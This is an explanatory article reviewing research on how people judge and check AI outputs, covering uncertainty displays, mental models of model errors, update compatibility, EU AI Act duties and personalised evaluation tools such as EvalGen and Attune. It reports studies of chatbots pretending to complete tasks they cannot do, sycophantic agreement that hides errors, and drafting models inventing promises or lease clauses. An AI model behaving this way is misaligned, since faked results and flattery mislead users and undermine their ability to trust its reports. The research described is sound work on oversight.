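One of Welzel and Vincent's measures of similarity, the Jaccard score, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the AI wrote "bats are blind" and the user copies it, the score is 1. If the user changes it to "bats cannot see", the texts share one word out of five and the score falls to 0.2, although the claim is just as false. Welzel and Vincent also measure similarity in meaning, which should be harder to lower by rewording, but no measure of similarity can show whether a sentence is true.

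Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to get the bars as low as possible. Another said, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." Either response could be reasonable, depending on whether the writer wants help with wording or wants the ideas to be their own. The students had no errors to find, so the test can't show whether the editor improves checking.

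### What the displays and pauses cost

| Design | Time | Satisfaction | Tested with errors to catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty for whole answers, steps or words | No significant difference | No significant difference in ratings of the AI | Yes, four of eight answers were wrong |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 2.10 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 without it | Willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 | Yes, four of eight answers were wrong |
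| Edit-based code highlights | 8.6 minutes per task, compared with 9.3 without highlights | Highlights rated 3.9 out of 7 | Yes, every program had errors |
| Cognitive forcing functions (2021) | Adds a delay or an extra step | Often lower | Yes, some of the AI's advice was wrong |
| VArify | No measurement | Mixed comments from six users | No planted errors, though one user found real ones |
| Reflective writing editor | No measurement | Mostly favourable comments from four users | No |

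Among the uncertainty displays, first-person doubt improved accuracy most clearly and took no extra time, but it also made people less willing to use the system. A company that judges a new phrase by how many users return might therefore drop one that helps users reject wrong answers. The general phrases did not reduce willingness to use the system, but they had no significant effect on accuracy either.

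Interruptions may also lose their effect with repetition. Someone who ticks VArify's box fifty times a day could learn to do it without looking at the diagram. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that users can start to bypass trivial interruptions, which is why they wanted the pause to show useful evidence. Their sessions lasted about an hour and covered only three questions, so they were too short to show whether people keep reading the evidence.

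## Learning where a system can be relied on

People who can't check every output could concentrate their checking on the kinds of task where the system tends to go wrong. To do that, they need an accurate sense of where it succeeds and where it fails. Most people form this sense by trying a few requests, seeing how the answers turn out, and guessing how the system would handle others.

A few successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails one task in ten will get its first five tasks right 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Success on one kind of task is evidence about another kind only if the two abilities are correlated.

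In people, related abilities often go together. Someone who can answer questions about economics can nearly always do simple arithmetic, because they learned it first. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes cases in which Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, broke this pattern. It correctly answered a question about how much of their extra income people spend, but got a short calculation with small whole numbers wrong. It also worked out football players' positions after some of them had swapped, but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

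### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues call the way people make these guesses the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is how likely a person thinks it is that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered question x′. The effect of seeing that answer is the change in belief

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is what the person believed beforehand.

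Vafa and colleagues measured these changes by asking paid online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects that included mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

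With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimate. Still, Vafa and colleagues were able to train BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change it. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. That figure is probably too high for ordinary pairs, because an earlier version of the model had rated all the test pairs as either especially likely (most of them) or especially unlikely to change people's estimates.

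According to BERT's predictions, people learn more from an AI model's failures than from its successes. They would change their estimate of how the model will do on another question 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people expect a model that fails an easy question about colours to fail a hard chemistry question too, but a right answer to the easy question tells them little about the hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can mislead people about a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones.

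Such guesses can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do arithmetic, and one of them can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who realizes that the first model can only do arithmetic uses it only for that and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equally many questions of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

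### More confidence in more capable models

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight language models by comparing what people would expect of each model with what it got right. They scored the match from 0 to 1 for users with different attitudes to risk. For a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, because mistakes would have serious consequences, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

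This may be because the score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. A more capable model gives people more successes to generalise from, so they also become more confident in its answers to questions it will get wrong.

The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, though, and it comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. BERT predicted people's beliefs, so nobody in this test decided whether to use a model. Each prediction also assumed that the person had seen only one earlier answer, and all eight models are now old. Still, the scores suggest that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. This is stronger evidence that people have false confidence in models generally than that larger models are especially dangerous.

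### Errors that people can learn

Experience should eventually correct some of these guesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people learn a system's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In the study's game, an AI called Marvin labels objects on an assembly line as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button that always gives the right label but earns nothing. Defects are random, so players can learn when to trust Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves.

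For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on small red circles, the player stopped accepting Marvin's labels for those but kept accepting them for small blue ones. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, before they worked out that colour didn't matter. Other players can make the opposite mistake and stop trusting Marvin about any small object, which costs them the money they could have earned on small squares.

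Players earned more when one simple rule, such as "red squares", described all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about others, players still improved with practice. When it was also wrong about 15% of the objects that didn't fit the rule, players hardly improved, and only about half chose the best action in each round. But the payments may explain part of this result. With a 15% chance of error, accepting a label earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a player who had learned the rule had little reason to accept.

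The football puzzles seem closer to this second version, because a user can't see any difference between them that would explain why the model failed only one. Bansal and colleagues point out that a system may use information its user can't see, and then its errors will look random to the user even if they follow a rule. They suggest that a developer choosing between two systems should sometimes pick the slightly less accurate one if its errors are easier to learn.

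The game is a simplified version of ordinary AI use. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter. Players also learned after every round whether their decision had been right, but the café manager might not. Carla would probably report pay of −$240, but if Dev didn't notice the missing overtime, the manager would count his shift as another success.

### When an update moves the errors

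Even an accurate mental model can become wrong when the developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it for the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

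The payments in the assembly-line game show how much it can matter to know where a system fails. Suppose Marvin labels 100 objects and gets 20 wrong, all of them blue squares. A player who accepts every label gains $3.20 (80 × 4 cents) and loses $3.20 (20 × 16 cents), so they earn nothing. Knowing that Marvin is right 80% of the time doesn't help them. A player who knows about the blue squares accepts only the other 80 labels and earns $3.20.

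Now suppose an update reduces the number of errors to 15. In this invented example, the player's earnings depend on where those errors are:

| | Objects Marvin gets wrong | Player still avoids only blue squares | Player has learned the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 blue squares | $3.20 | Not applicable |
| Update with no new errors | 15 small blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
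| Update with new errors | 15 red circles | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last row, the player accepts 80 labels, of which 65 are right and 15 are wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. A newcomer who accepted all 100 labels would earn $1.00, so the experienced player would earn more by ignoring what they had learned.

The player can recover, but slowly. If they need 50 objects to learn about the red circles, they earn about 10 cents on those objects instead of $1.60. After that, they earn 20 cents more per 100 objects than they did before the update, so it takes another 750 objects to make up the loss.

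Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

An update with no new errors scores 1. In the last row of the table, the old version got 80 cases right and the new one still gets 65 of them right, so the score is 65/80, or about 0.81.

The researchers tested this with players who worked with Marvin for 150 rounds. After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Players whose update added no new errors did better than those who kept the old version, but players whose update added new errors did worse, even though their version was more accurate.

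New errors also appeared when the researchers retrained real prediction software. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default or death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new version gets wrong 60% of the cases the old version got right.

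To reduce this problem, Bansal and colleagues added a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version had got right. A moderate penalty usually made the update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but near-perfect compatibility could greatly reduce accuracy. They tested this on small models that choose between two labels. A language model can give many acceptable answers to the same request, so its developer would first have to decide what counts as a new error.

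### Confidence that comes from the explanation

If a model's answers showed when it was unsure, users might not need to learn its error boundary. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell when a model is unsure. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants couldn't see those probabilities.

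One way to compare the models' confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that readers didn't get from the explanations.

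People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and someone used to better answers could reasonably have expected more.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third type of answer had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who treats detail as a sign of competence will therefore base their mental model of the system on something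 that has little to do with accuracy.

The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded. To estimate what would happen if it said "I am not sure" only when its own confidence was low, they analyzed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Among these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The expressions of doubt in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were random, so they couldn't have provided this information.

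However, people did not answer more of the questions correctly themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

### When the system hides its own limits

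Experience can also mislead people when a request appears to succeed but hasn't. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of mistaken beliefs in 11,429 conversations about Python programming, held between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot handled only text and could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. A language model picked out 754 conversations for people to examine, and 450 of these contained a request that assumed an ability the chatbot didn't have. For example, some users asked it to use data from a web address.

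An explicit refusal would have corrected the user's belief, but the chatbot refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or pretended to have done what the user asked. Among the most common mistaken requests, it refused least often when the result was easiest to fake. A user who asks for a summary of a web page and gets a plausible one will probably conclude that the chatbot can read web pages.

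These conversations can't show what the users believed. O'Brien and colleagues note that some may have been testing the chatbot with requests they expected to fail. The 450 conversations also don't give a reliable rate of misconceptions, because the researchers counted only eight types that are easy to see in a transcript. They recommend explaining a tool's abilities to users outside the conversation, since the chatbot's own replies are an unreliable guide.

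A chatbot's mistakes can also be harder to notice when it agrees with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix two faulty programs. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, one that supported the student's mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them.

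Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and did significantly worse on the task when they used the more sycophantic chatbot. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated them as equally helpful and reliable. Bo and colleagues designed the chatbots to behave very differently, using a hidden component that had the solutions and checked what the students wrote for misconceptions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm an ordinary chatbot does.

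Sycophancy makes it especially hard to learn where a system makes errors, because the errors depend on what the user already believes. If two people ask about the same fault, the one who starts with the right idea will get a better answer. The other will get a wrong answer that agrees with what they already thought, so they won't notice the error and learn from it. They also can't rely on the experience of a friend who will get better answers because they know more about the subject.

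### Warnings and accuracy figures

The simplest remedy is a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, patients or staff, and finds weak and mixed evidence that such warnings help. In one experiment, that ChatGPT warning did not change how often medical students took the chatbot's advice about a diagnosis.

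The review separates three things a warning might affect: whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they still use the answer. Most of the experiments measured only the last. If a warning has no effect, a designer needs to know whether people ignored it, had no good way to check, or checked and missed the error, because each problem needs a different solution.

An accuracy figure is more informative than a general warning. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found in large randomised experiments that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. But people can't tell from an average which outputs to check. In the assembly-line game, a player gained $3.20 from knowing which objects Marvin got wrong, but nothing from knowing that it was right 80% of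 the time.

### Telling people where a system fails

More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tends to fail. This helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. Similarly, if the café manager were told that the tool often miscalculates shifts that cross midnight, they could check just those shifts in a sheet of 400.

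Blanchard and colleagues also found that none of the studies they reviewed compared risky and less risky types of content in the same experiment. It is therefore unclear whether people who know that citations, for example, are often wrong will check them more carefully than other parts of an answer.

Someone also has to find out where the system fails, and this can require an expert. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had three experienced scientists question an AI system about their own papers. One scientist asked how researchers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into regular use. The scientist found the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, the source of most of what the team learned. A developer who reviewed the same answer noticed that details were missing but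 not that it had the tests in the wrong order.

The researchers used 68 questions and answers to draw up a list of 20 types of error, such as invented technical terms and made-up citations. Ten other scientists then questioned the system about their own papers. They noticed many incorrect or incomplete answers without help, but missed some subtler inventions and citation errors even though the answers were about their own work. The list seemed to help them find these errors. The study had no comparison group, so rereading the answers may also have helped.

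Martin-Boyle and colleagues also recorded which errors occurred with which types of question. A tool could use this information to show users only the two or three errors most likely in the answer they are reading. Checking for those would take less effort than checking for all 20, but nobody has tested this approach with people who lack the scientists' knowledge.

### Examples and training

A designer can also show users examples of a system's failures. Findings by Vafa and colleagues suggest this carries a risk, because people draw broad conclusions from a wrong answer. A manager who sees the tool miscalculate pay for one overnight shift might stop trusting all its pay calculations. Showing a similar daytime shift that the tool got right would probably help the manager see what made the difference.

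A designer could also turn such pairs into a short training session, in which users decide whether to rely on the system and learn after each decision whether they were right. Players in the assembly-line game got this kind of feedback, and they learned a consistent rule but struggled with an inconsistent one. Training can teach users a system's error boundary only if the system has one that people can recognise.

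A broader course can teach people how language models work and why they fail. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 211 students who took such a course. After each of seven assignments, the students reported how they had checked the AI's output, and most said they had used more than one method. They were more likely to run tests on structured tasks and to search the web on open-ended ones, which suggests that they adapted their checks to the task. But the study relied on the students' own reports, had no comparison group, and didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show whether the course made them better at checking.

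### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to provide information about the systems' limits. These systems include many that employers use to choose between job applicants or that banks use to assess people's credit. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's purpose, its level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could put people's health, safety or rights at risk. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them.

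These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

The instructions are for the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as an employer. Job applicants should benefit if the employer catches more mistakes, but Article 13 doesn't entitle them to the instructions. The two articles also do little for someone who asks a general chatbot about folate at home, because that is not normally a high-risk use. Article 50 covers more everyday situations and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable, but people don't learn from this where the system fails.

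Article 13 goes further than a general warning because it covers the circumstances that create risks as well as overall accuracy. It will help most if companies describe those circumstances so that users can recognise them in a particular case. For example, telling an employer that the system often misreads CVs with two columns would be much more useful than saying "Performance may vary with input quality".

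### When knowledge goes out of date

All these remedies depend on the system staying much the same. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python code, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. At that time, whether ChatGPT could run code for a user depended on their subscription and settings. Someone who learned that it couldn't, and never tried again, would now be checking by hand some calculations that ChatGPT could run.

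An update can also make a system worse in ways that are hard to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI attributed this partly to a training change that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Someone who had learned from experience that ChatGPT would challenge their bad ideas could have taken its new agreement as a sign that their ideas were good.

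How long users' knowledge of a system stays accurate depends on how often the developer updates it and how many new errors each update brings. In the worked example, a player needed 800 objects after the update to learn the new errors and recover the lost earnings. If an update with new errors arrived every 500 objects, the player would never catch up, even if Marvin's average accuracy rose each time.

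Knowledge about a model's failures therefore goes out of date sooner than knowledge about how people misjudge models. The football puzzle that Llama-2 failed doesn't show what a current model can do, but people may well still put too much trust in long explanations. A list of known failures should include the version of the system it describes, and whoever maintains it needs to retest the system after each update.

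Developers can do this best because they can run the old and new versions on the same cases before releasing an update. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how a model has changed. It would be most useful to tell the doctor that predictions for elderly patients had become less reliable, even if overall accuracy had risen from 95% to 98%.

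## Testing models on one's own tasks and by one's own criteria

Many users try a new model on a few tasks from their own work, often alongside the model they already use, and judge it by their impression of the answers. People call this vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and tried to automate it.

A survey of 51 volunteers, recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, found that 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. The survey is weak evidence about ordinary users, because only 6% of the volunteers,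 about three people, were non-technical.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They looked for reports that described a concrete test and gave a personal judgement, so the collection can show the range of ways people test models but not how common each one is.

The researchers conclude from both sources that people personalise two parts of the test. People choose what to ask, including how much background to give, and they choose how to judge the answer, for instance by its tone, by how tiring it is to read, or by whether they can paste it into their work without changes. Two people can therefore give the same request to the same two models and have good reasons to prefer different answers.

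### How the wording of a request can change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues built a program that imitates both parts:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of how that person asks for things and what they value in an answer.
2. A language model rewrites benchmark problems as this person might have asked them, while keeping the task the same.
3. Two models answer each problem. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, AI judges compare the answers from the user's point of view, giving more weight to the qualities that matter most to that user.

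The main test used 100 short Python problems and four invented users, or personas. The beginner, for example, is a student who uses Python in statistics courses and wants clear, well-explained code. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. This is how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company:

| Persona | Original problem | Personalised problem | Neutral rewording |
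|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

The judges took the persona's point of view in every column, so the rise in GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner persona, from 3% to 77%, came from how the request was written. Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so most wins depended on style. GPT-5.1 tended to go straight to a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. A beginner may therefore prefer GPT-OSS-20B when pasting in a bare textbook problem but GPT-5.1 when asking for an explanation. Even adding one to three words, such as "simple" before "function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16%.

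This is a good reason to test models with requests written the way one would normally write them. But no beginner took part in the experiment. Every figure in the table came from personas and AI judges, and the results depended partly on which models wrote the problems and judged the answers. When a different model wrote the personalised problems and GPT-5.1 was removed as a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 4% to 40%, though it still lost most of the time.

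The researchers checked some of the AI judgements against those of six graduate students, who compared pairs of answers from a persona's point of view. The students agreed with the AI judges about 89% of the time on original problems but only 50% of the time on personalised ones, where they agreed with one another only 40% of the time. There were only eight personalised comparisons, and several students said they had skimmed the longest answers, so Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive. The students also judged other pairs of models, so the check doesn't cover the 77% figure.

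### Why people can't simply list their criteria first

A more careful tester might write down all their criteria before looking at any answers, but this can be difficult. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six software engineers and computing PhD students to read 50 replies from a hospital chatbot and list criteria for good ones. The participants could pick out bad replies but struggled to say why they were bad. One pointed to a reply containing "it sucks", paused, and could say only that replies should not be like that. The participants also disagreed with one another. One wanted the chatbot to skip the sympathy and get to the point, while two others counted sympathy in its favour.

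Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present a tool called EvalGen that lets people work on their criteria and grade outputs in the same session. It is for developers who have written a prompt and want to check its outputs automatically:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The user can edit or delete them and add others, or can grade a few outputs before seeing any suggestions.
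2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion. Each check is either a short program or an instruction to an AI judge, and it passes or fails an output.
3. While the checks are being written and run, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades overall.

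The report card gives two figures. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check. The false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that fail at least one. EvalGen combines them into a single score:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

The score is high only if the checks catch most of the bad outputs and let most of the good ones through.

Before inviting users, Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen on two tasks, using criteria they had written themselves and 16 graded outputs per task. On product descriptions, the checks GPT-4 wrote caught 73% of the bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. On information extracted from conversations between doctors and patients, the checks rejected 10% of the good outputs but caught 33% of the bad ones, missing about 18 of 27. An earlier, fully automatic system had grades for every output and also caught 33%,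 which suggests that more grading alone would not have solved the problem. Newer models may write better checks.

### Criteria drift

Nine people who build products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They wrote checks for a prompt that picks up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describes each one. Eight of them were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. But their ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7 and averaged 3.8.

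One difficulty was that participants' standards changed as they graded. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns. Several participants also wanted to add criteria for kinds of mistake they had not expected. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

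The same criterion could also mean different things to different people. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike listed at all, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which suited only the second person's rule.

Drift in criteria can be a sign of learning. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected mistake now knows more about what they want. But someone who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realised that it was too strict, or may just have got used to the model's failures. Asking themselves whether they would make the same allowance for a person doing the job can help them tell which.

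Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria even with more time, because new outputs keep raising new cases. They compare this to judges refining a rule as cases come in. Their sessions were too short to test the idea.

### Criteria from the user or from the data

In EvalLM, an earlier tool, the user writes the criteria first. The tool then shows outputs side by side, and an AI judge compares them on each criterion. This suits people who already know what they want. According to Shankar and colleagues, EvalLM's design includes a way to measure whether the judge agrees with the user, but its user study did not cover that feature.

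*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system for scoring large numbers of texts, such as CVs or essays, by criteria drawn from the texts themselves. An AI model compares many pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one to the other. Attune merges these reasons into a list of criteria and chooses scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then describes each score with rules, such as "patients who are unresponsive get a 4".

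Users can correct the result by example. If they drag a text from a score of 1 to 3, Attune has to keep it there when it rescores the other texts, and it revises the rules to match. Users can also edit the rules and criteria directly or ask a chat assistant to edit them, and the assistant shows its plan for approval first.

Chopra and colleagues tested Attune on three sets of texts that experts had already scored. They compared it with an AI model that scored the texts from a prompt, which software had optimised using the same feedback that Attune received. This is how often each method gave exactly the expert's score, with Attune first:

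| Task | No feedback | One example per score | Written scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of patients' injuries (1 to 4) | 60% / 36% | 63% / 46% | 86% / 78% |
| Persuasiveness of essays (1 to 6) | 18% / 12% | 43% / 31% | 58% / 41% |
| Relevance of products to a search (0 to 2) | 56% / 54% | 57% / 54% | 62% / 56% |

Attune did better in every comparison. But both methods did better with written rules than with examples, by a large margin on patients' injuries. The rules came with the datasets, so someone had already done the hard work of settling them. A user who has a marking scheme or a house style should therefore start from it and use examples to find what it misses. The researchers also translated the written rules into Attune's criteria by hand, which ordinary users would have to do themselves.

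Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They scored three to eight texts by hand, and Attune showed how closely its scores matched theirs after each change. A surgeon found that even four or five patients were enough to help. The experts rated both the quality of the scoring and their sense of control 4 out of 5 on average. They had no other tool to compare Attune with, and the study did not measure whether the final scores were right.

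Unlike the people who used EvalGen, these experts rarely changed their criteria after first reviewing them. Criteria drawn from the texts may have covered most of what they cared about. The experts may also have trusted the list too soon. Some added a criterion, saw that it applied to none of the texts, and took this as a sign that the list was complete, although it showed only that the added criterion was unnecessary. Chopra and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete and that the AI's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its judgements.

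### Choosing a model to write to tenants

Someone could use these ideas without any special tool. For example, a hypothetical landlord wants to choose between two models, A and B, for drafting letters to tenants. They pick five letters they recently had to write and type a request for each into both models as they normally would, leaving out the tenants' names. Their first criteria are that a letter should be polite, short, and right about dates and amounts.

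| Request | What the landlord notices | Change to the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Remind a reliable tenant that the rent is nine days late | A politely mentions eviction. B asks whether anything is wrong. | Add: be only as firm as the tenant's record justifies |
| Announce a boiler repair on Tuesday at 10 | Both letters are fine. | None |
| Reply to a complaint about damp | A promises a repair within a week, which the landlord never offered. B says the landlord will inspect the wall. | Add: promise nothing that was not in the request |
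| Return a deposit, less $80 for a broken blind | A gives only the final amount. B's letter is longer but explains the deduction. | Change "short" to "short, but explain every amount" |
| Refuse permission to keep a dog | A refuses politely. B cites a clause that is not in the lease. | Add: invent no lease terms |

Under the first list of criteria, all five of A's letters would pass and four of B's would, since only B's letter about the deposit is too long. The landlord then has to regrade the early letters, which they read before adding some of the criteria. Under the revised list, two of A's letters and four of B's pass.

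Three of the changes add something the landlord cared about but had not thought to write down, and the change to "short" corrects a rule that was too simple. The list would have become worse if the landlord had instead decided to accept an occasional invented clause because models make such mistakes, since the landlord would not accept one from an assistant.

The five letters on the revised list still don't include one announcing a rent increase. The law may require a certain amount of notice for an increase, and the landlord would have to look up the rule to tell whether the letter gives enough.

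### What five letters can show

B wrote the better letter in three of the four cases where the landlord had a preference. That is weak evidence that B is the better model. If each preference were a coin flip, there would still be a 62.5% chance that one of the two models would win at least three of the four cases.

The comparison also favors B, because three of the four changes to the list were responses to A's mistakes. A fairer test would use five new requests and keep the revised list fixed while grading them. Hiding which model wrote which letter would also help, since the landlord may now expect B to do better.

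A perfect score on five letters would be weak evidence of reliability, as any short run of successes is. Five letters are more useful for finding common faults. A fault that occurs in a third of letters has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in five, but one that occurs in one letter in twenty has only a 23% chance.

A single failure is also easy to misread. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to writing prompts tended to generalise too far from one bad output and gave up on prompts that might have worked. The landlord could send the request about the dog several more times before rejecting B over the invented clause. If B invents a clause in most of its replies, that is a pattern to watch for, but even if it does so only once in ten, the landlord still has to check every letter that mentions the lease.

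After choosing a model, the landlord can send it the same five requests each time it is updated and compare the new letters with the old ones. Some of the people Itzhak and colleagues surveyed already keep a few favourite test prompts to reuse in this way.

### Which tools suit people who don't write code

EvalGen is a poor fit for the landlord. It is part of a program for building and testing prompts, and everyone in its user study had coding experience. Several wanted to read the Python checks themselves because they could verify a short program faster than they could grade enough outputs to test it. Someone who can't read code would have to rely on the grades. But grading letters as good or bad needs no technical skill, and a simpler tool could keep that feature.

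Attune has the best evidence that people outside software can use it, since its successful users included a surgeon and a teaching assistant. But it works by comparing many texts with one another, so it would be more useful to a letting agency with hundreds of draft letters than to a landlord with five.

MetricMate is meant for people who can recognise a bad output but can't explain what is wrong with it. The user drags outputs into groups, and a language model suggests how the groups differ. It can also break a vague criterion such as "friendliness" into smaller ones, such as whether the reply includes a greeting, and show examples that pass and fail each. If the user disagrees with a result, they can reverse it, and the AI judge receives the correction as an example. The tool would suit the landlord well, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues had not yet tested the finished version with users,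 and all six people in their early study had a technical background.

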